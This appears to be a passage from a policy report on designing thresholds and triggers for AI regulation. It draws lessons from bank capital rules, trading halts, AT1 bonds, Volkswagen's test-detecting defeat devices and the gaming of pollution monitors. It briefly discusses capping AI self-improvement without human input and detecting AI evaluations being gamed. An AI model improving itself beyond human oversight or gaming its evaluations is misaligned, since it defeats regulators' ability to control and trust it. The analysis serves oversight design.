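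Legislators worry that an agency will stretch its power, for instance by applying a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that limits future updates to, say, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. A legislature can also restrict the agency to a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26, so that the worst mistake it can make is known in advance.

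The regulated companies may also capture the agency, so that it serves their interests. They have the best information about training and the most money for lobbying. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons helps, but the GAO criticized the reasons for raising the supercomputer limits and the limits went up anyway. It would help more to let a formula lower the number automatically unless the agency publishes evidence for keeping it. Companies would then have to persuade the agency to act, whereas under most laws they benefit when it does nothing. Capture is a weak argument for leaving the number to the legislature, because companies lobby legislators too.

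An agency may also lack the staff to do the job. Arnold and Bernardo recommend naming a competent agency and paying for the data and expert advice it needs. Hiring is probably the hardest problem for a state, because the people who understand training runs best can earn far more at the companies that carry them out.

### Anthropic's proposal and California's recommendations

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. In June 2026, it proposed a framework that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

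These conditions largely address investor David Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but the proposal would not cover any dangerous model from a developer too small to meet either condition.

The new number will soon need updating. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, lowering a threshold by a factor of 10 offsets about 27 months of progress, less than the 38 months between the executive order and December 2026. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

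*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the federal bill Anthropic circulated in October was much less flexible. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder thinks AI might be fully automating its own improvement within a year. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. A built-in way to update the rules matters more in a national law that replaces state laws than in a state law, because no other legislature can correct the national one.

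California took a different approach in the recommendations that Governor Newsom published on 18 November 2026, following an executive order in September. They call for baseline standards and independent testing, and would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsom describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

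Even if the standards cover every company, the Legislature will have to decide which duties are too heavy for small firms. The state's announcement gives no number for that decision, the shutdown power, or the cap on AI self-improvement. An emergency shutdown can reasonably depend on an official's judgment, since emergencies are hard to define in advance, but the cap is harder to write without a measure. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so the law would need to specify how much of the remaining work people must do and how the state would find out if they stopped.

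## What financial regulation shows about automatic and discretionary action

California's proposed shutdown power would depend on an official's judgment. American bank supervisors had similar powers in the 1980s and often used them too late, so in 1991 Congress required them to act when a bank's capital fell to stated levels. Stock exchanges and some bank bonds also have automatic triggers, and financial crises have since tested all three.

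### Why Congress bound the supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to home buyers at fixed rates for up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. Many became insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned. Closing them all would have cost more than their deposit insurance fund held, so regulators loosened accounting standards and let many stay open, hoping they would recover. The owners had little left to lose and took bigger risks with insured deposits. The crisis eventually cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

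Politicians also pressed regulators to wait. In 1987 five senators met with officials who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California thrift. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for the senators. The government didn't seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost more than $2 billion.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision had not led the bank to raise its capital or fix the underlying problems. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would require them to.

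Congress adopted such a system, called prompt corrective action, later that year. It is based on capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The table shows the ratios that applied in 2011, when GAO audited the system.

| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / average assets | Main consequence |
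|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by ordering a sale of shares or replacing managers |
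| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Risk weighting makes a safe asset, such as a government bond, count for less than a business loan. Tier 1 is the capital that absorbs losses most reliably. A bank must meet all three ratios to be well capitalized, and falling below the minimum for any one makes it undercapitalized. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a growing bank that passes both risk-weighted tests, with 9 and 6 percent, but is undercapitalized because its Tier 1 capital is 3.5 percent of its average assets.

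The ratios set a minimum response, and Congress took away most of supervisors' freedom to be more lenient. Supervisors may still act earlier, and they can move a bank to a lower category if they find its practices unsafe.

### What the 2011 audit found

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 banks failed after becoming undercapitalized, and every one cost the insurance fund money. In principle, the fund should lose nothing on a bank closed with tangible equity of 2 percent, because the bank still owns more than it owes. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets for these 270 banks and 29.1 percent for another 25 that failed without ever being classed as undercapitalized. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO found that the fund's losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks subject to prompt corrective action, but the difference was not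 statistically significant.

Part of the loss comes from selling a failed bank's assets during a slump. But reported capital also fell too late. A bank's borrowers stop paying before the bank writes down their loans, and only the write-down reduces its capital. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized.

Suppose a bank starts with capital equal to 8 percent of its assets, loses 2 percent of its assets every quarter and recognizes each loss three quarters late. Its reported ratio reaches 2 percent after six quarters, when its true ratio is about −4 percent. If regulators take another quarter to close the bank, the true ratio falls to −6 percent. To close it at a true ratio of 2 percent, they would have had to act after three quarters, when it was still reporting 8 percent, so raising the threshold by a point or two wouldn't solve the problem.

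Other measures showed problems earlier. By the end of 2007, before most of the failures, troubled loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0 percent at healthy ones. A GAO model that combined several such measures estimated that banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalized had an average failure risk of about 20 percent over the following year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

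Supervisors could see trouble coming without the model. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalized. They had the discretion to act early but didn't use it consistently, the same failing GAO had found 20 years before. A joint evaluation by the agencies' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), likewise concluded that regulators had applied the capital rules properly but that the rules' reliance on capital limited their effectiveness.

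GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital, and the regulators generally agreed. But their revised ratios, which took effect in 2015, still measured only capital. The regulators raised the Tier 1 ratio for a well-capitalized bank from 6 to 8 percent and added a ratio for common equity, the capital that shareholders provide.

The regulators may have been wary of false alarms, since even a 20 percent chance of failing means four out of five such banks would survive the year. An early measure like this is suited to triggering a mild consequence, such as a temporary ban on paying dividends or growing quickly.

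### Benefits that the failures don't show

Losses at failed banks are also an incomplete test of the rule, because it may help most at banks that never fail. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques studied American banks in the 1990s and found that both undercapitalized and adequately capitalized banks raised their capital ratios in response to the rule, without taking offsetting risks. But banks were unusually profitable in those years, which made capital easier to build, so some of the increase might have happened without the rule.

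Officials described other benefits. The 90-day limit gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, and the FDIC said this led to higher bids. State regulators, who often faced strong pressure to keep a local bank open, could point to a federal requirement to close it.

The rule can also make recovery harder. Some investors avoid a bank near a threshold because closure would wipe out their investment, and one industry group complained that banks couldn't draw on their capital in a downturn, when they most needed it. Of the 299 banks that became undercapitalized but hadn't failed by September 2010, only 30 were clearly healthy by then. Another 46 had dissolved with little or no cost to the fund, and the rest were still in trouble. The recession probably explains much of this poor recovery rate.

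### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank met every requirement for a well-capitalized bank until California's regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. Its common equity was about 15 percent of its risk-weighted assets, more than twice the 6.5 percent required for that status.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts. Its parent company had about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to hold to maturity, so the losses didn't reduce its capital ratio.

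On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the following morning. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit. No rule based on quarterly accounts could have triggered action in two days. International rules on liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps for withdrawals, weren't designed for withdrawals this fast either. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that the outflows of 2023 far exceeded those assumed in the rules.

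The bank had also escaped some of the stricter rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required tougher supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, was among those who lobbied for a higher threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, leaving the Federal Reserve to decide how strictly to regulate banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose relatively light requirements for most of them.

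Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in the two years to December 2021. The old threshold would already have covered it at $71 billion. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank's liquid assets would have fallen about 9 percent short of the earlier requirements in December 2022 and 17 percent short by February. Its report, quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), says tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. But higher rates hurt nearly every bank, and few had both such large losses and so many uninsured deposits.

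Supervisors' discretion worked no better than the capital ratios. The Federal Reserve's review (2023) found that supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough about the ones they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks had. The Federal Reserve also blamed a change in supervisory policy. Vice Chair Michael Barr wrote in his cover letter that the change "impeded effective supervision", partly by lowering standards (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). A threshold that required action, such as a deadline for resolving serious findings, would have been more useful here than another power to act.

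### Trading halts

Stock markets can measure a fall in prices, their trigger for halting trading, almost instantly. After American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, exchanges agreed to stop trading during large falls so that investors could check the news, find cash and decide what to do.

The first thresholds were numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, and they soon went out of date. In 1988 the lower threshold, a fall of 250 points, was about 12 percent of the index. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by 27 October 1997, when the market first reached it, but the index had risen so much that this was only about 4.5 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour. Within 25 minutes of trading resuming, prices fell to the higher threshold and the exchanges closed for the day. They switched to percentages the next year. The current American levels date from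 2013, and China introduced a similar system in 2016.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Move of 5% |
| Closed for the day | Fall of 20% | Move of 7% |
| Use | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, at 7% only | 4 and 7 January 2016, at both levels |

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days, triggering a halt in trading each time. It never reached the 13 percent threshold, although it closed down 12 percent on 16 March. On 18 March it closed with a smaller loss than it had when trading stopped.

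China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. On the first trading day, the CSI 300 fell 5 percent, which triggered a halt, and its loss reached 7 percent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the fall from 5 to 7 percent took only a minute or two, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

Investors had other reasons to sell, because they were worried about China's economy and currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the thresholds were badly chosen for such a volatile market. Chinese shares had fallen more than 7 percent on several days in 2015, while the S&P 500 had not closed down that much on any day between December 2008 and March 2020. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good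 reason to expect a second one within minutes.

### Whether a halt makes traders rush

Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. Someone who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell at 10 a.m. if a halt looks likely, and that sale pushes prices closer to the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the possibility of a halt makes the market more likely to reach it.

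The evidence for a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. A 2003 study of individual shares in Taiwan, which could move by at most 7 percent a day, found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower one. A 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain. A Spanish share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting about five minutes, so a trader who waited lost very little.

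In 2021 a working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market, and it found no significant magnet effect. However, the exchanges were assessing their own system, and three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. Traders had hardly any time to rush to trade before those three halts, which makes them a weak test of the effect. China's regulator acknowledged a magnet effect when it suspended its system, and the speed of the second falls supports that view.

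The size of the effect probably depends on what people lose by waiting. A 15-minute pause does most investors little harm, but closing the market for the day can leave someone who needs cash unable to sell. A provision with a severe consequence should therefore set that threshold well beyond the one for the first, milder consequence, as the American levels do.

### Bonds that absorb losses

After the 2008 crisis, regulators wanted a source of capital that would appear automatically when a bank got into trouble, without a public bailout. Banks began selling contingent convertible bonds, which convert into shares or lose some or all of their value when the bank's capital ratio falls below a set level. Those that count as Additional Tier 1 capital are called AT1 bonds. For AT1 bonds that banks account for as debt, the international Basel III rules require the threshold to be a common equity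 ratio of at least 5.125 percent, and some issuers choose 7 percent.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, common equity of $8 billion and $2 billion of AT1 bonds with a 7 percent threshold. It loses $1.5 billion, so its ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets falls to 6.5 percent. Canceling $500 million of the bonds reduces what the bank owes by that amount and raises its equity to $7 billion, or 7 percent. According to SEACEN's *Loss Absorbency of Additional Tier 1 Capital Instruments under Basel III*, the Basel rules require a write-down at least large enough to restore the ratio, or a full write-down if that isn't possible.

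Credit Suisse's bonds had two triggers, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog. The bonds would lose all their value if the bank's common equity ratio was below 7 percent at a reporting date, or if there was a "viability event", which depended on a decision by the regulator.

Credit Suisse's ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets was 14.1 percent at the end of 2022 and changed little before mid-March 2023, according to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, a report by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA. If its risk-weighted assets had stayed the same, the bank would have had to lose half of its common equity for the ratio to fall to 7 percent. But after years of scandals and losses, customers no longer trusted the bank and were withdrawing money much faster than it could handle.

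On 19 March the Swiss government arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse by UBS, backed by state guarantees and emergency loans. FINMA (2023) ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. It argued that the state's extraordinary support was a viability event under the bonds' terms. It also relied on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended that day to authorize the write-down. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

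In 2017, European authorities had similarly wiped out the AT1 bonds of Spain's Banco Popular after a run on its deposits. The bank's last reported ratio was also well above the threshold. In both cases the mechanical trigger was based on losses, but the bank was failing because depositors were withdrawing their money.

### The lawsuits over Credit Suisse

About 3,000 investors challenged FINMA's order in some 360 cases. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court announced that it had revoked the order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The judges held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's help provided cash, not capital. They found no law clear enough to justify taking the investors' property, and they considered the emergency ordinance unconstitutional.

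The court also relied on an email in which Credit Suisse said, on the day of the takeover, that the bonds' terms did not allow a write-down. CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, a legal commentary, finds the judgment too formal. It argues that the bank faced a loss of confidence that would sooner or later have reduced its capital, and that it could not have survived the weekend without a large capital injection. This convincingly describes the bank's condition but doesn't settle what the bonds' terms allowed.

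FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases. The Supreme Court has since supported the authorities on related questions. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a decision upholding the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In October 2026 the court also ruled that the government had lawfully canceled bonuses for Credit Suisse's senior managers. *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court criticized the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. The case about the bonds was still pending on 22 October.

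Investors have also pursued claims outside the Swiss courts. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a suit against Switzerland, finding that the state had acted as a regulator rather than a market participant (Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026)). Other investors have begun disputes under investment treaties, with at least nine notices reported by January 2026 (IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026)). Even if investors win in Switzerland, they may not recover the bonds' full face value, because the bonds were trading at about 30 percent of it just before the takeover.

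Officials used their discretion to arrange a rescue in one weekend, while the automatic trigger would have done nothing. But more than three years later, it is still uncertain whether the write-down was legal. Much of the dispute is about whether emergency loans count as support that improves a bank's capital, which one sentence in the bonds' terms could have settled either way. A provision that gives an official discretion should define the events that permit its use as carefully as an automatic provision defines its threshold.

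Discretion also affected what investors expect next time. The authorities had a plan that would have imposed losses on another group of creditors after the AT1 holders, but they chose the takeover instead, and those creditors lost nothing. *The Credibility of Bail-In* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026) studies how this decision changed the prices of European bank bonds. According to Central Banking's *Credit Suisse's AT1 loss hurt regulatory credibility*, the paper finds that investors are now more doubtful that regulators will carry out such plans. That weakens creditors' incentive to monitor risky banks.

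### Looking better on the reporting date

Banks usually know in advance when someone will measure their finances. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 set off the worst phase of the financial crisis, used this knowledge to make its debts look smaller.

Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back a few days later. A repo is a loan, so the securities normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet. In a transaction called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash it received and relied on an accounting rule to record the transaction as a sale. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts appeared smaller. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

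Lehman removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet this way at the end of May 2008. It reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, and the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner calculated that the figure would otherwise have been 13.9. No particular value of this ratio triggered a legal duty, but investors and credit rating agencies watched it closely, which gave Lehman enough incentive to lower it.

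Large banks still shrink their balance sheets for reporting dates, often by legal and ordinary means. Writing for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, the economist Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks' dealers withdrew an average of $170 billion from an important American repo market at the end of each quarter. Many of these banks calculated their leverage ratios from quarter-end figures, while American banks had to use averages. The largest banks must also hold extra capital based on a score that has relied heavily on year-end data. Federal Reserve economists found in 2020 that American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by reducing their derivatives contracts.

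Averaging removes most of the benefit of shrinking just before a reporting date. Suppose a bank has $400 billion in assets for 85 days of a 90-day quarter and cuts them to $350 billion for the last five. A regulator who looks only at the last day sees $350 billion, but the daily average is $397 billion. In 2024 the international committee that writes the Basel rules proposed scoring the largest banks on averages for this reason. An AI rule based on the number of users or the size of a computing cluster should also use an average over the period, or a count on days the developer can't predict. Training compute is less exposed to this kind of manipulation because it is a running total.

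### When automatic action is better

Automatic action works best when officials have strong reasons to delay. A regulator who closes a bank faces angry owners and politicians immediately, while the savings to the insurance fund are uncertain and come later. An official deciding whether to stop a leading AI company's model would be in a similar position. A mandatory response also partly protects the official, because the company can't accuse them of singling it out.

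The measure has to reflect the danger soon enough for action to help, and people should be able to tolerate the consequence when the trigger is wrong. A market index is almost perfectly prompt, and a mistaken 15-minute halt does little harm. Bank capital is prompt enough only in a slow recession, at best, and closing a bank is hard to undo. Crossing the Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold would only have ended its promise to keep interest rates near zero.

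Discretion works better than an automatic rule when a bank can get into trouble in a way the rule doesn't measure, as Credit Suisse did. But discretion makes up for a lagging measure only if officials use it. American supervisors had early warnings and the power to act on them before 2008 and again before 2023, so more discretion would not have helped much. Instead, the law could have required them to order specific changes at any bank that had been on a watch list for 90 days, or to explain in writing why they hadn't, with a copy to an outside inspector.

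The same combination would suit AI. Reports of serious incidents lag behind danger, much as capital does. A first trigger could use earlier evidence, such as unresolved safety findings or a test score close to a dangerous level, and require the regulator to decide by a deadline. A second, based on confirmed harm, could suspend the model automatically. The regulator could act sooner than either trigger required but would need the legislature's permission to wait longer.

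## What emissions regulation shows about tests and their manipulation

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met legal exhaust limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, much as Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller on the dates when it had to report them. Some local officials have tampered with air quality readings that counted toward their own evaluations. The emissions and air quality cases are unusually well documented because researchers could check the official numbers with a second instrument, such as a satellite.

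### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it must show that the model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. A technician puts the car's driven wheels on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds for about half an hour while instruments measure the exhaust. Every car goes through the same pattern in similar conditions, so the results are comparable. But *How They Did It*, a study by Contag, Li and colleagues of software used to cheat emissions tests, explains that a standardized test is also easy to recognize.

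Volkswagen's engine computer tracked how far the car had traveled since it started. If distance and time matched a known test pattern, the software left the emissions controls fully on. On other drives it reduced them, which saved fuel or cleaning fluid and reduced wear on parts of the exhaust system. A later version also checked the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers. Contag and colleagues analyzed 924 versions of engine software and found such a feature, which American law calls a "defeat device", in 406 of them.

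The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. The contract was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over routes that represented conditions in large American cities (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). The engineers also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

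On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both passed the roller test at California's laboratory. A third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard on the road, so ordinary driving could not explain the gap between the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results.

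After California and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking questions, Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update. New tests still found too much NOx, and the EPA withheld approval of the 2016 models until the company admitted what it had done. In a September 2015 notice, the agency alleged emissions of up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The notice covered 482,000 cars in the United States (MotorwayAmerica's *EPA charges Volkswagen with diesel engine emissions controls violations*), and Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide used the cheating software, according to Scientific American.

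A $69,000 road study found excess emissions from Volkswagen cars that years of official laboratory tests had missed. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

### Testing on the road

The problem was wider in Europe. Before the scandal, ICCT (2014) published measurements from 97 road trips by 15 new diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the European NOx limit. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit, according to the University of Michigan.

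Most of these carmakers had not hidden their software. They relied on an exemption that lets a car reduce its emissions controls to protect the engine, and many cars reduced them in ordinary cool weather. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this exemption cannot cover a setting that operates for most of the year. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal conduct from using loopholes to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, but both have the same effect on people who breathe the exhaust.

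From September 2017, new types of car in the EU also had to pass a road test. A technician attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, country roads and motorways. Traffic and weather vary, so the software can't match the trip to a stored pattern. Because the instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's, the rules allow a margin above the diesel limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer.

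| New types of car from | Permitted multiple of the limit | Highest passing result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The first margin was larger than instrument error alone could justify because it also gave carmakers time to redesign their engines. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only legislators could change. They won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the rules did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue. The court did not decide whether the margins were lawful. A drafter who needs such a margin can avoid this dispute by writing it into the law with a schedule for reducing it.

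Road measurements since then have generally found much lower NOx from diesel cars that had to pass the road test than from those sold just before the test became mandatory. Emissions can still rise in conditions that the test excludes, such as extreme cold. The next EU standard, Euro 7, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026. It keeps the 80-milligram limit for diesel cars but requires them to meet it for longer.

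Courts are still hearing cases about the older cars. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. That October a trial began in London, with closing arguments scheduled for March 2026, over claims that five other carmakers had used defeat devices. The companies deny the claims.

### Air quality triggers in the United States

The Clean Air Act applies a measured trigger to whole regions. State and local agencies run air monitors, and the EPA uses the readings to calculate a "design value" for each location. For fine particles (PM2.5), the design value is the average of three yearly means. If that average is above the standard, which the EPA lowered to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, the EPA can designate the area "nonattainment".

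The state must then adopt a plan to clean the air, which can include stricter permits and costly controls for industry. If the plan is inadequate, the EPA must impose sanctions, such as restrictions on highway funding. A regional council estimated in 2017 that even the mildest designation could cost the San Antonio area up to $27.5 billion. Companies and the agencies that run the monitors therefore have reason to prefer low readings.

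Many air pollution monitors used to run only one day in three or six, because a technician had to collect each filter by hand. The EPA published the monitoring dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the days when the monitors were off. The study covered 1,193 sites where the monitor ran one day in six, and the satellite observed them whether or not the monitor was running.

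Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on the five days when the monitor was off. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it disappeared when they had been far below. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. After the agency removed the monitors at 490 sites, the gap there closed, almost entirely because the air became dirtier on days when the monitor would have run under the old schedule. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything other than the monitoring schedule.

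Local governments probably helped lower pollution on monitored days. Zou also examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less and save energy because of bad air. Officials were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. These warnings do reduce pollution, so nobody falsified the readings, but the readings no longer represented the whole year.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a larger effect in data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9 percent, or 0.6 micrograms, higher on days when monitors that run one day in three were off. Suppose such a monitor reports an average of 8.9 micrograms, which meets the standard. If the air averages 9.5 on the other two days, the true average is (8.9 + 9.5 + 9.5) / 3 = 9.3, and the area should be in nonattainment. The evaluation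 identified 173 sites where the air was worse on unmonitored days, and accounting for the difference would put 31 of them above the standard.

The two studies disagree about which schedule matters. Zou found almost no average gap at one-day-in-three sites, while the inspectors' analysis of one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. The inspectors' pollution estimates also drew partly on readings from ground monitors, so estimates for monitored and unmonitored days could differ for technical reasons. The EPA said its own analyses, which it didn't share, did not support the findings. It accepted the recommendations anyway, and in December 2024 it stopped publishing the schedule.

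An agency generally has to report only 75 percent of its scheduled samples, so it could also avoid a high reading by planning monitor maintenance for a day when it expects smog. A preliminary EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites were missing a larger share of their data on high-pollution days. The inspectors found no proof that anyone had caused this on purpose. They also describe a company in Texas that received a nearby monitor's readings every five minutes and, according to press reports, used them to decide when to emit less. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after a similar allegation.

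### Where the monitors stand

A monitor that runs every day can still miss pollution if it is in the wrong place. Research from 2018 by Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang found that some American monitors appear to be in cleaner parts of their county, for instance upwind of a large source. Resources for the Future's *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* points out that statistics can't show why officials chose a site. Rent, electricity and safe access also affect the choice.

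Most counties have no PM2.5 monitor. Daniel Sullivan and Alan Krupnick used satellite data to estimate that 54 counties that officially met the standard failed it. According to Resources for the Future, where both worked, counting those counties would raise the number of people living in failing areas from 23.3 million to 47.6 million. In Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022), the economist Meredith Fowlie said that satellite estimates are "informed guesses", while a ground monitor measures pollution directly. Satellite data is therefore better used to decide where to put the next monitor than as the sole basis for imposing duties on a county.

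### Blue-sky days in China

In the 2000s, China's central government judged cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed within 100. Between 2006 and 2010, air quality contributed up to 20 points to a city's environmental grade:

points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%

A city with 80 percent blue-sky days received about 18.2 points, and one with 85 percent or more received all 20. One more blue-sky day in the year added about a tenth of a point, whether the index had fallen from 101 to 100 or from 200 to 50. The easiest way to gain points was therefore to improve, or misreport, days when the index was just above 100. Cities reported their own data, and promotions depended partly on the results.

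Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. In about half of them, the number of days dropped sharply just above the cutoff for PM10, a category that includes coarser particles. In an extreme case, Chengdu reported 52 days just under the cutoff and none just over it in 2007, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

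A city could honestly add days below the cutoff by closing factories when smog was likely, but Ghanem and Zhang argue that no official can control pollution precisely enough to produce a sudden break in the figures. They also found the suspicious patterns more often on clear days with little wind, when a false report would be harder to notice. They call their results suggestive because they had no independent readings for most cities.

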